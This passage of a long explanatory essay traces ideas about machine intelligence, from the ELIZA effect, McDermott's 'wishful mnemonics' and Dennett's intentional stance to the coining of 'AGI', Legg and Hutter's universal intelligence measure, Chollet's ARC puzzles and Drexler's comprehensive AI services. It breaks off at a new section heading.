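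Weizenbaum had no measurements to support the claim about delusion, though he had known for years which ones would help. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that ELIZA was meant as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, though this account of Weizenbaum's motives is a hypothesis. As early as 1962, Weizenbaum had joked that one could score an AI program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they stayed fooled. In his 1966 paper he proposed making ELIZA gradually worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it, and asking what people come to believe about it when they know it is a machine. He never ran these experiments, but psychologists have since done similar work, some of it with users of today's language models.

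Weizenbaum did not name the phenomenon, and it is unclear who first called it the ELIZA effect. The Eliza Archaeology project cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described it as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols produced by computers. Judging how much is warranted requires an independent way of knowing how much understanding the program has, which ELIZA's script provides. Weizenbaum also suggested a general test of whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, since keeping a conversation going proves little.

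### A routine called UNDERSTAND

ELIZA's users could not see its rules, but Drew McDermott thought that the people who write such rules could fool themselves almost as easily. He made this accusation in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), a polemic against his own field. A computer runs a routine in the same way whatever the programmer names it. If a programmer calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND, McDermott wrote, he is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 instead, then see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

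Suppose a researcher reports that his program understands stories because a procedure called UNDERSTAND reads each sentence and updates a list called BELIEFS. If we rename them G0034 and G0035, we can say only that G0034 turns each sentence into a string of symbols and changes G0035, which is no reason to speak of understanding. The claim needs evidence that doesn't depend on the names, such as correct answers to questions about stories that the program's author has never seen.

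*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, quotes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs of the time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program contains only the statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

ELIZA's script has labels of this sort. It attaches the tag BELIEF to the verbs "feel", "think", "believe" and "wish", but the tag only marks four words that some patterns treat alike, and it would work the same under another name. The queue that produced the remark about the boyfriend is called MEMORY. The name is partly accurate, since the program does store sentences and bring them back. But a person who remembered the boyfriend would take him into account in other replies as well, while a sentence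 in the queue affects only the reply that prints it.

Renaming can remove a bad argument for a program's understanding, but it cannot show that the program lacks understanding, just as relabelling a region of someone's brain G0034 would not show that the person understood nothing.

### "Reasoning" and "hallucination"

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended McDermott's complaint to the present. She counts wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Another is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any success in one domain is a step towards general intelligence. The other two are the assumptions that what is easy for people is easy for machines and that intelligence is all in the brain.

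"Machine learning" is one of Mitchell's examples. A person who has learned something can usually apply it in a different setting, but getting machines to do so was still an open problem with its own research field. Names of tests can be wishful too. Researchers had published a "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and a "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and programs had outscored people on both, leading to a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Yet the tests covered only limited versions of these skills, and in many of them programs could find the right answers through statistical shortcuts. A name borrowed from a broad human ability makes a narrow result look like progress towards general intelligence. Language models have since made some of what Mitchell said about the limits of machines out of date, but her point about names still holds.

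McDermott's exercise also works on current labels. Companies sell "reasoning models", which are LLMs trained to write out long intermediate text before they answer. If we rename this step G0034, the claim becomes that a model gives more correct answers, in mathematics for example, when it performs G0034 first. Anyone can test that claim, and it is important where it holds. But the word "reasoning" also suggests that the intermediate text records how the model reached its answer, and higher scores are not evidence of that. To test this, an experimenter would have to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

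"Hallucination" is the usual word for a confident falsehood in a model's output, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. It is true and useful to say, in neutral terms, that a model sometimes produces fluent sentences that are false or have no basis in its sources. But "hallucination" also suggests a breakdown in something like perception, because a person who hallucinates has senses that normally work and have temporarily failed. An LLM produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting text. Shrager's alternative, "confabulation", avoids the suggestion of faulty senses, but it is another clinical term and implies a failure of memory. Neither word is wishful, since no company wants its product to hallucinate, but unflattering labels can also mislead people about how a machine works.

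### Dennett's defence of mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, first in a 1971 article and most fully in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that careful people can sometimes describe machines in mental terms. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and the thing's composition, as when predicting the fall of a stone. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. The owner of an alarm clock expects it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.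 (Philosophers call states "intentional" if they are about something, as beliefs and desires are.) People constantly predict one another's behaviour this way, and it usually works, although nobody can predict a friend's behaviour from the state of his neurons.

Dennett held that a thing whose behaviour one can reliably predict in this way, across a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires, and that no further inner fact is needed. He excluded cases where attributing beliefs adds nothing to the prediction. One could say that a lectern believes it is standing at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but anybody could predict that it will stay put without attributing a belief to it.

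Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, and so had no need to attribute beliefs to him. Dennett thought they would still miss something real. The broker could place the same order by telephone or in writing, and his movements would be quite different, but in both cases he would want the shares and believe he could get them.

Block's look-up table is a problem for the stronger form of this view, since one could predict its replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. Anyone who agrees with Block about the table must deny that successful prediction is enough for having a mind, and Searle would deny it too. Their objections are compatible with the more modest claim that mental vocabulary is justified as a description wherever it predicts better than the alternatives, and this is the claim that matters for deciding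 how to talk about software.

### A chess program and ELIZA

Dennett's favourite example was a chess program. If a player attacks the program's queen with a pawn, an observer who assumes that the program wants to win and has registered the threat will predict that it moves the queen, takes the pawn or does something better. That prediction is usually right, even in positions that have never occurred before, and it holds for programs that work quite differently inside. Someone who took the design stance would have to follow the program's search through perhaps millions of positions to reach the same result. The intentional description also remains reliable when opponents do their best to find its weak points.

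Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the code specified this tendency, which emerged from many other rules, but an opponent who knew about it could prepare for it. McDermott does not object to a description like this, because the program would still bring its queen out early if every routine were renamed.

One of Mitchell's examples of misleading talk comes from the lead researcher on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, who said that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. The remark is defensible by Dennett's standard. AlphaGo computes an estimate of its chances of winning and uses it to choose moves, and "thought" is an ordinary word for that estimate. The remark misleads only listeners who also expect the program to have feelings such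 as relief.

Taking the intentional stance toward ELIZA means treating it as a therapist who wants to help and believes what patients tell it. If a man typed that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, such a therapist would be puzzled and might wonder whether he was widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum gave this inference as a goal for a future version. If "my wife" is the man's first mention of family, the 1966 program prints TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. Someone taking the intentional stance would wrongly expect ELIZA to show surprise, ask about glorps and react to a contradiction.

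The intentional stance has some success with ELIZA. A user who has never seen the script and plays the part of a patient can expect encouraging questions, and will mostly get them. But that success ends when the user steps out of the role. The design stance takes almost no effort here, because the script fills about two printed pages and a careful reader can use it to work out most replies word for word. Predicting ELIZA's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it is therefore less accurate than using the rules, and saves hardly any work.

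A mental description of a program is useful if it helps people predict what the program will do in new cases, including awkward ones, more accurately or with much less work than a description of the mechanism would. It is misleading to the extent that it leads people to expect things of the program that don't happen. The same phrase can therefore be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. For example, "it wants to win" is a good guide to a chess program's next move but not to whether the program minds being switched off. Saying that a language model "knows" a fact is useful if the model also answers correctly when someone rephrases the question, and applies the fact in a problem that doesn't mention it. Calling a system "generally intelligent" raises far more expectations, for instance that it can learn an unfamiliar job and notice its own mistakes, and each of them needs checking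 separately.

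## The coining of AGI and the formal definitions of intelligence (1997 to 2019)

### A title for a book

In 2001 a group of AI researchers planning a book could not agree on a title. They wanted to revive the aim of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name and whose participants hoped for machines with the whole of human intelligence. By 2000 people also used that name for chess programs, spam filters and the recorded voices that guide shoppers. The group rejected "Real AI", and nobody was happy with "Synthetic Intelligence", according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, then proposed "artificial general intelligence" because the book was about machines with general abilities and the abbreviation was easy to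 say. Ben Goertzel, one of the book's two editors, adopted the title in 2002, and the book came out in 2007.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology and its risks. People in AI had not noticed the paper. Around 2005 Gubrud, whom the group did not know, mentioned his earlier use of the term in one of their online discussions. He had in mind systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. His use of the term therefore included a comparison with humans from the start.

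In the book's title, "general" marked a contrast with narrow programs. Humans were the best example of generality rather than the standard a machine had to meet. Goertzel's short definition of general intelligence, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources", doesn't mention people. Luke Muehlhauser quoted it in *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which he then ran. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass that point on the way to superintelligence. Musser explains that how general a system is differs from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the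 first LLMs were general but could barely put a sentence together.

The two soon merged in ordinary use. By 2013 Muehlhauser was treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. Human ability probably became the standard because it was convenient, since anyone testing for broad competence needs something to compare a machine with, and people are the obvious choice.

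### Can the definition wait?

Muehlhauser answered the common objection that AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to say much about it. He argued that people often do useful work with concepts they have not defined precisely, such as "number" and "self-driving car".

Both examples are good, but they differ from AGI because people could agree on what counted as success without agreeing on a definition. People calculated for thousands of years before logicians of the late nineteenth century defined "number", because they agreed on the results, and anyone who doubted that seven and five make twelve could count. Engineers who disagreed about the exact meaning of "self-driving" could still agree on whether a car had crossed the city without anyone touching the wheel. With AGI, people can share the same test results and still reach different verdicts, as they did on GPT-5.

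The reply therefore works for research but not for announcements. An engineer can try to make a program remember more, or apply what it learned in one job to another, without knowing whether the result will count as AGI. But someone who forecasts the year AGI will arrive needs the definition first.

Muehlhauser did not put it off entirely himself. He described a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs of the day, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. This resembles many people, he noted, but the bundle would lack the capacity to take on fairly arbitrary new problems or transfer what it had learned. He then listed four operational definitions, in what seemed to him to be increasing order of difficulty:

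- The program fools half the judges of the Loebner Prize in a free conversation of 30 minutes that includes sound and pictures.
- A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee.
- A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
- AI programs could completely automate economically important jobs. This is the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research.

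Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test, though he admitted that it is a little unfair, because no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. He expected to choose a new definition within twenty years. The tests can also give different results. A program without a body could do an accountant's job but fail the coffee test, while a robot trained for kitchens could pass the coffee test and no other.

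Muehlhauser ended with a warning from history. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The statistician I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to ultra-intelligent machines. Deep Blue showed that both forecasts were wrong. Newell and his colleagues had foreseen this possibility, writing that there might be a trick to chess that was to thinking what the wheel is to the leg. Muehlhauser added that in the 1960s he might have taken a driverless car for a sign of AGI, but Google built one partly by mapping the roads precisely in advance.

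The people who chose these milestones relied on a loose idea of general intelligence to predict which achievements would lead to the rest, and they were wrong. More precision would not have helped by itself, since "plays chess at grandmaster strength" is already precise. They needed a definition that didn't depend on any particular task.

### Legg and Hutter's equation

Legg had meanwhile begun a doctorate under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and together they tried to define intelligence formally. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

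An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. An environment is whatever the agent deals with. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because not every agent can be told its goal in words. A dog, for example, is trained with treats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning both coins if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

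If agents are scored by adding up their rewards, which one scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round and sticks to it. Another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, then gets 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. A discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, would decide between the two agents, but somebody would have to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards total at most 1, however long the agent continues. How much speed matters then depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

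The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including the rule by which it pays rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that keep to the limit of 1. It contains infinitely many, from guessing coins to chess and far beyond.
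- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can carry out any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of program length halves it.
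- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum.

Infinitely many environments cannot all be given an equal share of the weight, so Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple ones. They justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, and point out that intelligence tests already reward it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which examiners mark as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

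The equation ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess but little elsewhere, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. This program fails in an environment that rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, since its table doesn't include its previous action. A program that also records its recent actions succeeds there and scores higher still. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, weights them by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

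Legg and Hutter's measure defines general intelligence in the sense meant by the book's title. It makes no reference to humans and sets no threshold. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score especially high on it, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The measure also depends only on behaviour. They wrote that they did not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so Block's argument about the look-up table doesn't persuade them. For a closely related version of the measure, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a program like Block's table, which merely stores AIXI's moves for a long enough opening stretch, can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

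### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine. A task that takes three bits to describe on one machine may take five on another, and this can change which agent scores higher. In a toy case with only two environments, agent A earns 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while agent B does the reverse. On the first machine, environment 1 has a complexity of 3 and environment 2 has a complexity of 5. A therefore scores 2⁻³ × 1 + 2⁻⁵ × 0 = 0.125, and B scores 2⁻³ × 0 + 2⁻⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.031. A second machine works like the first, except that it produces environment 2 wherever the first would produce environment 1, and vice versa. This swaps the two complexities, so A now scores about 0.031 and B scores 0.125.

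| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with K = 3 and 5 | Score with K = 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on one machine and a quarter as intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of reference machine can change the ranking of agents, even though a well-known theorem limits its effect on complexity. Any reference machine can run another machine's programs with the help of a translator program, so a change of machine adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. An extra hundred bits hardly matter if an object's shortest description takes a million. But K is an exponent in the equation, so each extra bit halves a weight, and two bits were enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A translator of a given length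 also makes the largest relative difference to environments with the shortest programs, which are the ones that count most.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple, but they had no proof. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large.

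One of their constructions starts from the first action AIXI takes. In one environment, that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward for ever. A new reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight and leaves 1 per cent for all the others. AIXI, built for the old machine, now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new machine is still permitted because every other environment keeps some weight. Cutting a weight to a hundredth is equivalent to making a program about seven bits longer, so a very short translator is enough to do it.

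Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, which is fair, because a designer would have to build such a machine around a particular agent's weaknesses. The proofs therefore do not show that two sensible machines would give a capable agent very different scores. But nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. One proposal was to use a stable average over all machines, but no such average exists. Another is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Since the mathematics does not settle which tasks matter most, whoever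 chooses the reference machine decides, just as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten equal weights, though their choice is easier to see.

A further obstacle is that no program can compute K. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for the job, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Finding a short program always gives an upper limit for K, but in general one cannot know that nothing shorter exists.

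Legg and Hutter were not troubled by this, because they were offering a definition, not a test. Randomness also has a good mathematical definition, although no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating their measure by generating environments from random programs, running the agent in each and weighting its results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, remarking that a practical test was "not straightforward" to build. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already devised a related, usable test, the C-Test, which replaces K with a computable complexity measure that also counts running time. Test-takers continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity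 of 12 and continues with g, because two series alternate in it. People have taken the test, with plausible results, but it only requires them to spot patterns, not to act.

Even a perfect approximation might not tell employers or regulators what they want to know, because a high value of Υ indicates an ability to learn in many kinds of possible worlds and they are interested only in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with substantial built-in knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI would. AIXI would be a dangerous driver, for example, since it would have to learn about roads from nothing. Google's driving software would drive better, even though AIXI would outperform it in most environments unrelated to driving.

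### No free lunch

The equation relies heavily on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Giving every possible task the same weight would avoid the appeal, but the no-free-lunch theorems imply that all agents would then perform equally well on average.

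David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997. It concerns programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, every search program does exactly as well as every other, including one that guesses at random. A similar result holds for programs that learn from examples, and a small case shows why. There are eight sequences of three binary digits, and a program sees the first two digits and has to predict the third. One program always predicts that the third digit will match the second, and another that it will differ. Each of the four opening pairs is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so any prediction is right once and wrong once, and every program gets four of the eight sequences right.

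*The Relativity of AGI* uses this result to reject the definition of AGI as the capacity to learn any task from data. The argument is decisive against a literal reading of "any task", because every learner needs assumptions about what it is likely to meet, and an assumption that helps with some tasks must hurt with others.

The theorem depends on weighting all problems equally, however, and in the world some problems are more common than others. Fewer than one in a thousand long binary sequences have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Nearly all the rest are noise with nothing to learn, and they make up almost all of an average over all sequences. The sequences that people care about, such as tides, sentences and the course of an illness, are full of regularities. A learner that expects regularities will do well with these, and will lose only in worlds where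 the past is no guide to the future. The theorem also applies to human brains, yet people learn a great deal. A machine that can learn anything people have ever had reason to learn may therefore still be possible, even though the theorem rules out one that is good at every conceivable problem.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

If every measure of generality has to weight tasks somehow, the definition can include the weighting, as *The Relativity of AGI* proposes. Under its definition, calling an agent an AGI requires specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and the limits on computing power, memory, data, time and tools.

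Once someone has named these, the agent has to meet nine conditions. It must do well at most tasks from the distribution, adapt to a new task within a limited number of tries, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills and withstand small disturbances. It must also pursue goals that people describe only in general terms, do better with tools than without them, judge its own chances accurately and respect constraints. Because all nine are required, an agent so capable that tools added nothing to its performance would, oddly, not be an AGI.

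The paper derives several theorems from this definition, all more modest than its conclusions. One states that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This proves the theorem, but hardly anyone uses "general intelligence" to mean doing a single task, and the proof does not show that whether an agent counts as an AGI varies among distributions broad enough to be of interest.

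The paper also presents a theorem that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can turn an AGI into something that is not one, so long as there is any task at which the agent fails. The proof needs a larger change. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10 per cent of tasks, and the agent fails on 2 per cent. To disqualify it, somebody has to shift about 8 per cent of the total weight to tasks that it cannot do. A tiny change is enough only if the agent was already close to the limit, so this fragility is ordinary vagueness at a boundary.

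A theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to the paper, an agent fails the robustness condition if a disturbance harms its performance on any noticeable share of tasks. But the condition allows some failures. If it allows them on 10 per cent of tasks and the disturbance does harm on 1 per cent, the agent passes. The theorem holds only if the condition allows no failures.

The paper's boldest claim is that no computable procedure can certify that an agent is an AGI, and that an agent therefore can't certify this about itself. The claim rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can examine the code of every other program and always determine correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to programs in general, including those that never stop, whereas the paper's agents have to stay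 within fixed budgets. If the list of tasks is also finite and each agent has to finish within a set time, an examiner could in principle run the agent on every task and count the successes. Where the theorem does apply, it applies equally to "plays legal chess" and every other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still establish such properties for a particular program.

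The paper also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors", because AGI is not an event that could happen at a particular time. This is right about a forecast that names no tasks. But a forecast that AI will be able to do nine-tenths of the jobs in a given census, at no more than the present wage, names the tasks, the standard and the budget, and could turn out true or false in a given year. The paper establishes that "general" is incomplete without such details, and the simple comparison of two distributions is enough to show this.

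### Chollet: how cheaply a system learns

A budget raises the question of what a system needed to become good at its tasks, which a list of tasks leaves out. Legg and Hutter had discussed whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. They decided that handling a hard problem at once is a sign of experience, and that intelligence lies in how quickly one learns to handle it. But their definition left out how much computing power a system uses. They argued that if a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

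François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a widely used software library for neural networks, made efficiency the centre of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task tells us little about a system's intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, or they can train it on practically unlimited examples. In either case the finished program may be excellent at the task and unable to learn another. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, and took three quantities into account:

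- Priors are what the system knows before it starts, such as the rules of chess or the idea that objects persist when out of sight.
- Experience is the amount of practice or data that it gets.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in which it has to perform differ from those it has practised on.

A system's score is roughly proportional to the generalization difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same level in a new game whose difficulty is 10 in some suitable unit. Both began with priors of 2, but one needed experience of 3 and the other of 98. The first scores 10 ÷ 5 = 2 and the second 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, although a test of skill would rate them equal. Chollet's full formula averages such scores over the whole range of tasks, so its result also depends on the choice of tasks. He used the range of human abilities as his reference,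 whether or not these are truly general. Nobody can compute his formula exactly either, because he measured the three quantities with a form of Kolmogorov complexity.

The puzzles he published with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are an attempt to measure the same thing in practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that every shape drops to the bottom edge, or that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

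The puzzles are designed to control each of the three quantities. To keep priors equal, they require no language or school knowledge, only notions that people acquire very early about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. To limit experience, they give only a few examples of each rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them. To keep generalization difficult, each puzzle has its own rule, so storing the answers to old puzzles doesn't help a program solve new ones. Children could solve many of the puzzles, but for about five years, Huxiu notes, no program won the prize offered for them.

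Still, an ARC score does not measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it is only the share of puzzles solved and is not divided by the solver's experience. The puzzle itself provides only the three examples, but a solver may have had far more experience beforehand. A developer can generate hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles and train a program on them, and an LLM has read a large part of the internet. Such a system may score as high as a ten-year-old who has never seen this kind of puzzle, yet be far less intelligent by Chollet's formula.

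ARC-AGI-3, the version on which GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, brings the test nearer to the definition because it lets researchers compare how many actions a machine and a person need in an unfamiliar game. It does not count the machine's earlier training. Including that would require a common unit for a model's training data, a person's childhood, and what evolution built into the person before birth.

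## Does intelligent software mean one mind? (2008 to 2026)

Anyone who applies Legg and Hutter's equation or Chollet's formula must first decide what counts as one agent or one system. That is easy with a dog or a chess computer, but hard with a language model that is holding thousands of conversations at once. People usually skip the question by speaking of "the AI". That phrase makes it easy to infer that because the software shows intelligence, there is an intelligent being, and that this being must therefore have one will, a single set of aims behind everything it does.

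Either step can fail. Intelligent results can come from an arrangement of parts. A company can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone, yet few people conclude that the company is a thinking being in addition to its staff. Even if there is a being in the software, there may be many of them, as when copies of one program advise both sides in a lawsuit. Or the being may have no aim beyond its current task.

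### Drexler's pool of services

Writers on the dangers of AI warned against the temptation to imagine machines as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, did so in 2008 in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One of his examples was the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that any creature would find her attractive, though a giant insect would have no reason to. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise described human minds as a tiny cluster in "the vastness of the space of possible minds".

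Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, thought the warning did not go far enough. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that minds of every kind are a tiny cluster among possible intelligent systems. Theorists of AI risk usually modelled an advanced AI as a rational agent, which chooses whatever action best serves its goals. That model began as an idealised picture of a human decision-maker. The theorists had removed the human values and failings but kept what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot", and put the AI in it.

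Drexler's alternative is "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). A service is a task done for a client, such as translating a text. Drexler takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which he thinks engineers can provide as another service. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. One program drafts a design, another trains it on old scans, a third looks for faults and a fourth tests the result. Together, such programs could meet almost any demand, although no single program can do everything or needs a goal that outlasts the job. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

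Drexler's argument relies on separating learning from doing. Legg and Hutter had treated intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, but Drexler thinks the word covers skilled performance too. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories would still strike us as intelligent. In healthy people the two abilities go together, but AI developers usually train a model and then release a fixed version. They can then collect data from every copy in use, train a better version and send it to every machine. A very capable program therefore need not modify itself. In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler adds that "self-improvement" sounds exotic only if "the AI" does it to its "self". In practice, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI programs do more and more of them.

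John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a number, its utility, and people in AI safety often assumed that a whole pool of such agents would act as a single maximiser. Drexler answers that consistency is a weak requirement, since even a program that never does anything meets it. Rational agents also don't have to maximise anything together. There is no standard way to add up their utilities, and game theory has cases in which each agent's best choice leaves all of them worse off. The owner of several programs can also consult them separately and have one criticise another's proposals, which is impossible with a single agent.

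Drexler shows that very capable AI could exist without a single agent in charge. His forecast that developers would build it that way has a mixed record. He thought that translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would be, or easily could be, the work of largely separate systems, but one LLM now translates, proves theorems and writes software. In the forecast's favor, companies release models in fixed versions and run many copies of each. But the line between learning and doing has become less sharp, since a model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, by keeping a record of what has happened, without being retrained.

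### The people who wrote the data

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, also denies that there is a being behind the output, but his reason is that a model's ability comes from the people who wrote its training data. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, he described a language model as a form of collaboration between those people. He compared it to a much larger Wikipedia whose contents a program has blended statistically. Lanier wants companies to trace which people contributed most to a particular output and to credit or pay them. If somebody orders an animated film about talking cats in the style of an oil painting, for example, the painters, writers and voice actors whose work contributed most would be owed credit or payment.

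This justifies remembering the contributors, but it is a weak reason to deny that a model is intelligent. People also get their language and most of their knowledge from others, and we don't describe a doctor as a collaboration between the people who wrote her textbooks. Developers also train recent models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so some of their abilities did not come from anybody's text.

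In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of them let people use what others know, often in simplified form. When the price of tin rises, for example, a manufacturer can use less of it without knowing that a mine has closed. On this view, it is more useful to ask who benefits from such a technology, and what the simplification leaves out, than to ask whether a model is about to become a superintelligent agent.

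The two descriptions are compatible, however. A tax office is also a social technology, yet it pursues aims over many years and can harm people none of its clerks wanted to harm. A system that runs on other people's knowledge may likewise be able to act as an agent.

### Counting a thousand conversations

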